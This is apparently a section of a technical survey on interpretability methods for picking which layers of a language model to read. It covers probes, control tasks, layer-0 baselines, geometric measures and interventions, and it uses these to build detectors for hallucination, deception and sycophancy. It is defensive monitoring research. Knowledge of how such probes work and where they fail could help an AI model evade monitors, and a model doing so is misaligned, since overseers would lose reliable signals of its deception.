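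### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers may also credit the model with something the probe learned in its own training. If a probe can identify the word "walk" from a hidden state, it can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure a probe's ability to learn such associations itself.

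*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for parts of speech. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so "walk" might be tagged as an adverb, and these tags replace the real ones in both the training and test data. A probe can then succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe scores 0.97 on real tags and 0.71 on random ones, its selectivity is 0.26. If a neural-network probe scores 0.97 and 0.92, its selectivity is 0.05. The second probe is just as accurate on the real tags, but it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words.

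Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. The networks were more accurate at predicting which words are grammatically linked, and changes to their design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular remedy, randomly switches off units during training, but it often didn't increase selectivity.

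Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were substantially more selective. The second layer may not represent grammar better, because the control task in effect tests whether the word's identity is readable, and this often gets harder with depth. Suppose part-of-speech accuracy is 0.95 at both layer 2 and layer 20, while control accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.35. Selectivity then rises from 0.35 to 0.60, although parts of speech are no easier to read. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes at one layer than for comparing layers.

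High selectivity does not seem enough to conclude that the hidden states genuinely encode a property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that they do. Similar words have similar embeddings, so a linear probe at layer 0 could classify many verbs correctly by their resemblance to other verbs and still fail on random tags. Its selectivity would be high even though context contributed nothing.

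A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut that the dataset makes likely. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run leads the model to the right answer. It scores the probes by AUROC rather than accuracy. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position.

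One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate at that position but removes any link between the labels and individual states. All 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity compared with this shuffled control, with a mean of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they must have used more than position. The same design would suit a hallucination probe, with answer length or topic in place of position.

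### The layer-0 baseline

Including layer 0 in the sweep is an easier check. Layer 0 is the token embedding, which contains no context, so if a probe succeeds there, the words alone are enough to predict the label.

Before the BERT study, Tenney's group had measured how much context adds to several tasks. The baseline was a probe on ELMo's word vectors before any context had entered them. These are its F1 scores, which combine missed and false labels into one number out of 100:

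| Task | Words without context | ELMo with context | BERT-base with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| Parts of speech | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Dependencies | 80 | 94 | 95 |
| Coreference | 75 | 84 | 90 |
| Semantic roles | 74 | 90 | 91 |
| Constituents | 69 | 85 | 87 |

BERT scores 96 on named entities, but a baseline that uses only the words scores 92. On the last four tasks, BERT gains 15 to 18 points over the baseline, which leaves much more for a layer sweep to explain. The baseline uses ELMo's vectors rather than BERT's own layer 0, so BERT's gains reflect both the effect of context and differences between the models.

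For some labels, context may add nothing. Finnish marks case and number with endings, so "talo" means "house" and "talossa" means "in the house". *Case–Number Dissociation in Finnish Noun Embeddings* (Nikolaev, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) probed each layer of BERT for these properties, and also tested fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever its context. FastText scored about 89%, slightly higher than BERT. A high score for case at some BERT layer is therefore weak evidence that BERT computed the noun's role from the sentence.

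A low score at layer 0 is harder to interpret. In *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2026) probed six multilingual models on text in five languages. Average probe accuracy rose by between 73.5 and 80.7 points from layer 0 to layer 1. They conclude that information about language becomes accessible immediately after the embedding.

One layer can't do much processing, but its attention step can bring in words from the whole preceding text. A probe on the final full stop is at chance at layer 0, and a steep rise in its accuracy at layer 1 may show only that information about the earlier words has reached that position.

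A classifier trained on word counts or on the average of all the embeddings is therefore a fairer baseline for a detector that reads the last token than that token's own embedding. If this baseline does nearly as well as the best layer, the sweep has mainly shown where the wording becomes readable from the last token. The comparison is especially important for the deception probes on Gemma 3 that passed 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers.

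### How far word vectors depend on context

Without training any probes, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's hidden states differ between contexts in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The main measure, self-similarity, takes a word's hidden states in $n$ different contexts and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{SelfSim}_l(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j^l, h_k^l)$$

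The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If "bank" occurs three times and the pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, its self-similarity is their average, 0.6. Self-similarity is exactly 1 for the token embedding.

Raw self-similarity can be misleadingly high, because all the states at a layer may point in roughly the same direction. In GPT-2's last layer, even two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine similarity between random words. If that average were 0.5 in the example, the corrected self-similarity of "bank" would be 0.1.

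After this correction, upper layers were generally more context-specific than lower ones in all three models. A related measure, maximum explainable variance, is the share of the variation in a word's states that lies along a single direction. It sets an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace all those states. After a correction, it averaged below 5% at every layer.

Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the most context-specific states, even though their meanings hardly vary. The words around them vary enormously. Self-similarity is therefore affected by any influence of the surrounding text, whether or not it helps to settle what the word means, so a change in self-similarity across layers does not necessarily show meaning taking shape with depth.

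Ethayarajh's third measure, intra-sentence similarity, helps to describe that influence. It is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the words in a sentence and the mean of those vectors. When it is high and self-similarity is low, the vectors within each sentence have simply moved closer together. In ELMo, words in the same sentence became more alike in upper layers. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words, so context must affect its vectors in some other way.

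### What holds in newer models

If states come to depend more on context, the word itself may become harder to identify from them. Consistent with this, Li and Subramani found that linear probes for a word's dictionary form became less accurate with depth, while probes for its grammatical ending (inflection) stayed accurate. The pattern was similar in models from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B and across six languages. In two model families that they followed through training, probes for dictionary form peaked early and then slowly declined, while probes for inflection remained accurate.

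One possible explanation for these results is simply that the model gradually replaces information about the current word with information that helps predict the next one. Tense and number constrain the words that follow, which would explain why they stay readable. This is a conjecture, because probe results cannot show why training preserved one property and not the other.

Li and Subramani also ran control tasks. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lexical identity. They infer from the near-zero result that the models store lexical relationships by memorisation. But that result would be expected however the models work. With few exceptions, a word determines its dictionary form, just as it determines its random control label, so a probe that recognises words can learn either set of labels. There are also thousands of dictionary forms, with little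 regularity to exploit. The control therefore can't distinguish knowledge in the model from memorisation in the probe.

Their comparison of probe types raises a similar problem. They describe lexical identity as becoming progressively nonlinear in deeper layers, which would normally mean that a neural-network probe could still read it after a linear one had failed. But the linear probe did better, by 0.2 to 0.5, and its lead shrank towards the top layers. A neural network should match a linear probe, so theirs probably overfitted or trained poorly on so many rare classes. Lexical identity did become harder for their linear probe to read, but it may have survived in nonlinear form.

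An earlier version of Li and Subramani's study covered eight tasks, and in announcing it they said that modern models rediscover the pipeline order found in BERT. In BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, they placed parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, names and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations in later ones. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in July 2026, covers only lexical identity and inflection. The claim about order makes it more likely that the BERT result generalises, but the claim would need the same checks on context length and probing method before anyone relied on it.

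In 2024, Jin and colleagues extended the idea beyond grammar under the name "concept depth". They probed Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models on factual, emotional and inferential tasks, which they ranked in that order from simplest to most complex. Probes generally did well on the simpler tasks in shallow layers but needed deeper layers for the more complex ones.

Wording may partly explain this. A review that contains "dreadful" is easy to classify from that word alone, while a question that requires two steps of reasoning usually has no such clue. A concept could seem shallow because its dataset is full of giveaway words, and the same concept might appear deeper with a more carefully balanced dataset. Concept depth is best understood as a property of both the concept and the examples used to test it. Someone building a detector can use the ranking to choose which layers to try first, but it can't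 replace a sweep across layers on data that resemble the intended use.

### Present, readable and computed here

If we conclude from a probe's success at layer 20 that the model computes the property there, we are making three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. A probe that beats chance on new examples shows this for the position it reads. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because another probe might succeed, as in the earlier example where the label depended on the product of two coordinates. For all positions together, finding information at a layer doesn't show that it first appeared there, because the data-processing inequality implies that a layer can't contain information about the text that earlier layers lacked.

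A linear sweep measures whether the information is linearly readable. This is usually enough for someone building a detector, who needs an accurate score but doesn't have to know where the model produced the information. The score may still come from a correlated shortcut rather than the intended property, so the layer-0 baseline and a well-chosen control matter even for practical work.

Saying that a layer computed the property is a much stronger claim. The residual stream carries earlier results to later layers, so inflection that is readable at layer 20 may have been equally readable at layer 0. Even a sudden rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next doesn't prove that the later layer computed the property. In the earlier example of the flooded river bank, a probe on "flooded" could improve at layer 2 even though the model had combined "bank" and "river" a layer earlier, at another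 position.

Probing each layer's update separately from the running sum (the residual stream) can help distinguish new information from old. Li and Subramani did this for attention outputs, averaged over the heads in each layer. Their probes' ability to read lexical identity from those outputs fell sharply in the middle layers and then partly recovered, while lexical identity remained easier to read from the residual stream. This suggests that the stream was carrying much of it up from lower layers, though feed-forward updates could also have contributed. Testing whether the model uses the information at any of these layers requires interventions on the hidden states.

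## Measuring layers without labels

The results of a probing sweep depend on the labels and the probe as well as the hidden states. Other measurements, which need neither labels nor a probe, describe how a layer's hidden states are arranged, such as how many directions they spread over. Researchers can compute these measurements on any text. If the measurements correlated well with detection performance, researchers could use them to choose which layers to read before collecting examples of hallucination or deception.

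### Matrix entropy and effective rank

Stack the hidden states of a text's tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute $K = ZZ^\top$, the table of all their dot products. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ give the amount of the states' total squared length that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, convert them into shares and take the entropy of the shares:

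$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If all the states lie along one line, $S$ is 0. If they spread equally over $n$ directions, $S$ is $\log n$, so $e^S$ works as a count of directions. For example, two tokens with the states (2, 0) and (0, 1) give eigenvalues of 4 and 1, which are shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy $S$ is then 0.50, and the count $e^S$ is 1.65.

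Effective rank is a similar count based on the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the example these are 2 and 1, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.89. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so effective rank is never smaller than $e^S$. (A theorem in *Layer by Layer* has this inequality the wrong way round, as the example shows.)

The formula gives prompt entropy when applied to the tokens of a single text, and dataset entropy when applied to many texts, each represented by the average of its token states. A layer could represent all the tokens of a text almost identically, giving low prompt entropy, and still keep different texts far apart.

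### Curvature and invariance

Curvature measures how sharply the hidden states turn from one token to the next. It is the average angle between successive steps $v_k = h_{k+1} - h_k$, where $h_k$ is the hidden state at token $k$. States at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line, so their curvature is 0 degrees. States at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a curvature of 90 degrees. Unrelated vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space have a curvature of about 120 degrees, because each step partly reverses the one before.

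To measure invariance, Skean and colleagues corrupt each text twice, by splitting words and adding typing errors, and compare the two copies. "The quick brown fox" might become "The quDUk b rown fox". They use three scores:

- InfoNCE is the log loss for picking out a copy's partner from among all the texts. It is low when the two copies are close together and far from everything else.
- LiDAR treats each text as a class and measures how tightly its corrupted copies cluster.
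- DiME uses matrix entropy to compare correct pairings of copies with random ones.

Higher LiDAR and DiME values mean more invariance. All three scores test robustness to misspelling, which is much narrower than robustness to paraphrase.

### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

Points along a spiral vary in two directions, but one number is enough to locate each point, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Entropy and effective rank would count both directions because they don't account for curvature.

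The two-nearest-neighbours estimator, TwoNN, finds this number from distances alone. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, start from the fact that volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$th power of the radius. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is constant nearby, the volume out to the first neighbour and the extra volume out to the second are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution. Their ratio is $\mu^d - 1$, where $\mu = r_2/r_1$, and the density cancels out. It follows that the share of points with a ratio of at most $\mu$ is

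$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{-\log(1-F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

To estimate $d$, one computes $\mu$ for every point, sorts the values, and sets $F$ for the $i$th of $N$ values to $i/N$. One then plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimate of $d$.

Suppose five points have these ratios (the first might have neighbours at distances of 2.0 and 2.2):

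| $\mu$ | $F$ | $\log \mu$ | $-\log(1-F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.262 | 0.511 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 1.609 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.609 | infinite |

The last row has no finite value, so we drop it. The least-squares line through the other four has a slope of 2.0, which suggests that the points lie on a surface. Real estimates use thousands of points, and Facco and colleagues discard the 10% with the largest ratios. Discarding these points raised the estimate from 6 to 22 on a difficult 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, but only changed it from 14.1 to 13.9 on a 14-dimensional cube.

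*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut for estimating dimension, $d = \log 2/\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the median ratio of the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest. A median of 1.41 implies two dimensions, and a median of 1.07, meaning the second neighbour is typically only 7% further away than the first, implies about ten.

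*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat data as locally flat. But its estimate depends on scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, TwoNN gave the correct dimension, 2. With larger samples, neighbouring points were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRIDE, an extension of TwoNN that compares more distant neighbours and is more robust to noise. Users can repeat it at several neighbourhood sizes and look for a range in which the estimate is stable.

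### The advantage of middle layers on embedding tasks

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, so that software can compare texts. Skean and colleagues tested the layers of several models as sources of such vectors. The models included the next-token predictors Pythia and Llama 3, BERT, the state-space model Mamba, and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted for text embeddings. The test used 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark: ten on classification, nine on rating how similar two sentences are, six on clustering, four on reranking search results and three on recognising matching pairs.

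In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. The table adds results from an earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024):

| Model | Paper | Last layer | Best layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2025 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 6.5 |
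| LLM2Vec-8B | 2025 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 2024 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 3.5 |
| LLM2Vec-8B | 2024 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 2.1 |
| Mamba-130M | 2024 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 4.0 |

These are oracle-layer gains, so they are upper limits. For Pythia-410M, the gain nearly doubled between the two papers, mainly because the last layer scored lower in the later one. Both papers describe 32 tasks from the same benchmark, so the size of the gain seems sensitive to details of the evaluation, although its direction was the same every time.

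Skean and colleagues then compared the label-free measures with the task scores, layer by layer, in Pythia-410M. They used distance correlation, which runs from 0 for independent quantities to 1 for strongly dependent ones and also detects curved relationships. All the measures correlated strongly with the scores. DiME had the strongest correlation, and curvature and InfoNCE were also high. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest correlations instead.

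Distance correlation doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative, and the signed correlations are harder to interpret. In Pythia, layers with lower LiDAR and DiME did better on the tasks, though low values mean less invariance to misspelling. Lower dataset entropy also went with better scores, although the paper's theory links higher entropy to more robust states. The entropy relationship did not carry over to LLM2Vec-8B, where the layer with the lowest dataset entropy scored 50.4, compared with 63.9 for the last layer.

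### Transformers, state-space models and encoders

How prompt entropy changes with depth depends on the architecture. In Pythia it falls sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern researchers call a compression valley. The valley deepens during training and is deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT, an encoder whose tokens can attend in both directions, keeps high entropy throughout. Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention, has a flatter curve than Pythia.

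Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as useful compression, with the middle layers discarding noise and keeping what matters, and they attribute it to autoregressive training. But Mamba also learns by predicting the next token and has no deep valley, so autoregressive training isn't enough to produce one. Mamba's middle layers still beat its last layer by a margin similar to Pythia's, so a model can have this advantage without a deep valley.

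The paper's own results on vision models also show that a dip in entropy doesn't always come with better performance in the middle layers. AIMv2, an autoregressive image model, has such a dip, but its middle layers have no advantage. BEiT, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, has a marked dip in dataset entropy, yet its accuracy rises through to the last layer.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributes the compression mainly to huge activations at the marker that starts the text. Many attention heads put most of their weight on this marker, which has no meaning of its own. In six models, the norm of the marker's hidden state became extremely large at the same layers where entropy fell.

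A single token can do this. Suppose 100 tokens have states of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Their entropy corresponds to 100 directions. Adding one state of length 100, at right angles to the rest, reduces the number of directions to 1.1, because the new state accounts for 99% of the total squared length. The other 100 states haven't changed, and a detector that reads the last token might not be affected. This explanation would also fit Mamba's flatter curve, since a model without attention has no attention sinks.

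The 2024 paper compared two models of equal size on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In Llama3-8B, entropy in the intermediate layers had a correlation of −0.43 with accuracy. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship. However, its accuracy was 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which left little above-chance performance for entropy to predict.

Low entropy isn't always a good sign in these studies either. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, has higher prompt entropy than Qwen 2.5. Skean and colleagues take this as evidence that the math model retains more context. If low entropy can mean useful compression and high entropy can mean useful retention, judging which layer is better also requires a task score.

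### A peak in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension tends to rise in the middle layers, which seems at first to contradict the entropy results. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured it with GRIDE in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), using OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models, all with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer.

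The states have 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the five models, it peaked in a phase that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the phase ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually smaller peak near the last layer.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy compares tokens within one text and can depend mostly on a single vector with a large norm. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts and used only the distances between near neighbours. Tokens within a text could therefore become more alike while the differences between texts became more complex.

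Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model first completes a full analysis of the text's grammar and meaning. Two controls support a link between the peak and language. Shuffling the words kept the dimension low at every layer, and an untrained Pythia had no peak.

Probing results support this. Through the peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and which words it contained. Probes for swapped words, out-of-place words and reversed clauses reached or came close to their highest accuracy within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there. In OPT, the peak came late and the accuracies levelled off late too, which is the best evidence that the two are linked. After the peak, accuracy mostly stayed high while dimension fell. The peak therefore marks roughly where these properties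 become readable, and many later layers may serve a detector just as well.

Models that predicted text better tended to have earlier peaks. The rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and prediction error was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The 15 data points, one for each combination of model and text collection, came from only five models, so they aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

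An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the meaningful information is in the low-dimensional layers between two peaks in dimensionality. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to method. Valeriani's group averaged the hidden states over tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Brain-imaging studies offer a partial parallel. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used each layer's hidden states to predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. Across layers, intrinsic dimension correlated with prediction quality at 0.85 to 0.96 in four models, though a linear measure of dimension gave a correlation of −0.05 in Pythia. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such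 studies and found that middle layers usually matched brain activity best, with exceptions among speech and video models. They treat this as a qualitative pattern because the studies' data and methods differ so much. A good match with brain activity doesn't show that a layer is good for detecting anything in particular.

### Whether the geometry explains the performance

Strong correlations across layers are easy to obtain. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, but neighbouring layers are so similar that they provide far fewer than 24 independent observations. Any two quantities that change smoothly across layers and reach a peak or low point near the middle will correlate strongly. If task scores peak at layer 12, even "distance from layer 12" will correlate strongly with them, even though it contains no information about the hidden states.

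Comparing checkpoints from training is a slightly stronger test. Cheng and Antonello followed Pythia-6.9B through nine checkpoints and found that the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension moved during training before settling at layer 13, where the prediction of brain activity also peaked. The architecture alone therefore can't determine which layer has the highest intrinsic dimension. But training also changes the model in other ways, so some other learned property could be responsible for both peaks.

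There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that entropy determines how well a probe works. An invertible linear map can raise or lower the entropy of a layer's hidden states, and change their curvature, by stretching some directions and shrinking others. An unpenalised linear probe trained on the mapped states would score exactly the same, because its weights can undo the map. The Mahalanobis distance with an accurate covariance would also stay the same. Entropy can still matter in practice, since penalties and small samples make some directions harder to use, but then its effect depends on the detector.

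This may account for part of the gain on embedding tasks. For the 22 of 32 tasks that aren't classification, the benchmark compares vectors by similarity or distance without training a classifier. A few dominant directions in the last layer could distort these comparisons, while a trained probe could learn to give those directions little weight.

The tasks are mostly about topic, intent and similarity of meaning. One of the 32, on toxic comments, resembles a safety classifier, and none involves a model's own false statements or hidden aims. The average score across tasks could peak at mid-depth even if a particular property were easiest to read at another depth. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* finds that the amount of useful information rises and falls irregularly across layers, and concludes that good transfer depends on identifying the layers that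 suit the task.

Measures of a layer's overall geometry, such as entropy, could miss a safety-relevant signal. A probe for deception may need only one direction, along which activations on ordinary text hardly vary. Removing that direction would barely change the layer's entropy but could reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the causal link has not been established. They propose removing layers inside and outside the peak, and restricting the dimension of particular layers while the model processes text. If dimension matters in itself, restricting it at the peak should damage the model's handling of language more than restricting it elsewhere.

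## Interventions that test whether a layer's information is used

A probe can score perfectly on information that the model never uses. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state both equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers use only one of them. A probe on the other coordinate has an AUROC of 1, but setting that coordinate to zero would leave the model's output unchanged. Randomizing the weights of every later layer would not change the probe's score, which depends only on the hidden states and the labels.

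Researchers test whether a model uses the information at a layer by changing the hidden state there during a run and measuring the effect on the output. They may remove a direction from the state, add one, or swap in a state from another run.

### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They began by training a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. They then subtracted from each state its component along the probe's direction. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the new state is

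$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), the state (3, 2) becomes (0.96, −0.72), whose dot product with $w$ is zero. The probe now gives every changed state the same output, but a new probe might still predict the property from another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the changed states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

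Removing any large set of directions could harm the model, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the correct label for the removed property and retrained the part of the model after the removal. If word prediction recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

These results are for BERT-base's final states, which have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time when nothing was removed.

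| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
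| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's prediction accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it by 28 points more than removing random directions did. BERT's output step therefore seems to use parts of speech but not phrase boundaries, although probes can read both.

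Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important for word prediction. The evidence is weak, because they had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did nearly as much damage. When they masked the word to be predicted, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal.

They then removed coarse parts of speech at one layer at a time. With the words visible, a probe could read this property with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it hurt performance most at layer 11 of 12, lowering it by 41 points. With the words masked, removing it hurt most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the property accurately only in layers near the top. Neither result matches the BERT pipeline, which placed parts of speech in the lowest layers.

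### Later layers can compensate

If removing information at a layer has little effect, the model may not use it, or later layers may have recovered it. Elazar and colleagues tested for recovery by removing coarse parts of speech at one layer and training new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, the new probes' scores fell by only 6 to 13 points after removal at any of the first seven layers, but by 17 to 46 points after removal at higher layers.

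Later layers can recover the information because the method removes only what a linear probe can read. In the earlier example where the label depended on whether $a$ and $b$ were equal, a linear probe could not read the label, so the method had nothing to remove, but the next feed-forward network could compute $ab$ and make the label readable. The removal also left BERT's special marker tokens unchanged, so attention might have brought some information back from them.

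Comparing the effects of removing information at different layers can therefore be misleading. After a removal at layer 2, ten later layers could compensate for the loss, but after a removal at layer 11, only one could. The effect at layer 11 could be large partly for this reason, rather than because the model uses part-of-speech information more heavily there.

### Swapping states between two runs

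Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different input. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it on LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers. Their prompts gave two examples of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a third statement for the model to label. In one prompt this was the true claim that Toronto is in Canada, and in the other the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. The procedure was as follows:

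1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the hidden state at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer replace the state with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the log probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE.
4. Repeat for every token and layer.

Three groups of states had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the prompt's last token, where decoding the state directly already gave words such as "true". The third was at the statement's last word and full stop. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so any difference between their states must have come from the city's name through attention. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the third group represents whether the statement is true.

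In LLaMA-2-13B, the group at the end of the statement extended up to layer 15. True and false statements also formed visibly separate clusters in later middle layers, so truth seems to stay readable at the full stop even after patching there no longer affects the answer. This is probably because the relevant information has already moved from the full stop to the prompt's last token.

Patching swaps the whole hidden state, including everything else that differs between the Toronto and Chicago statements. It can show where the model uses some difference between them, but not that the difference is their truth value.

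### Adding a direction

Steering tests a particular direction by adding it to the state:

$$h' = h + c\,\theta$$

$\theta$ is the direction and $c$ sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark took $\theta$ from probes trained on statements about cities and added it to the states at the end of statements about Spanish words. They scaled $\theta$ so that adding it once would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

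To measure the effect, let $D$ be the average of P(TRUE) minus P(FALSE) over a set of statements. The normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If false statements average −0.6, true ones 0.8 and steered false ones 0.5, the NIE is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. An NIE of 0 means that steering had no average effect, and 1 means that the model labelled steered false statements TRUE as confidently, on average, as it did true ones.

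In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction trained on the city statements and their negations had an NIE of 0.85. The logistic regression direction trained on the same data had an NIE of only 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The earlier example with two correlated coordinates suggests why. The best probe in that example subtracted 0.9 times a coordinate whose mean was the same in both classes. Subtracting it cancels noise during classification, but adding the probe's direction to the state also moves the state along that coordinate, where true and false statements don't differ on average.

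Marks and Tegmark also tried a difference-of-means direction from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It had an NIE of 0.70, although the text contained no true or false statements. Truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), so the model may have been responding partly to how likely a statement seemed. The evidence that it uses truth in particular is weaker than the figure of 0.85 suggests.

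These experiments steered a whole group of states at once, so they don't rank the layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the best layers for detecting and steering deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For detection, they chose the earliest layer at which a difference-of-means probe reached its highest cross-validated AUROC. For steering, they showed the model transcripts without the behaviour, added each layer's own direction to the transcript's tokens and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. They computed the NIE from the probabilities of YES and NO and chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total. These are the layers they chose, out of 32:

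| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The best detection layer coincides with a steering layer only for deception, and even there it is poorly determined, because deception probes scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. For the other two behaviours, the best detection layer comes nine or ten layers after the last steering layer. Timing may again explain the gap. The question comes after the transcript, so steering has to change the transcript's states before the answer token attends to them, whereas a probe can use those states at any layer.

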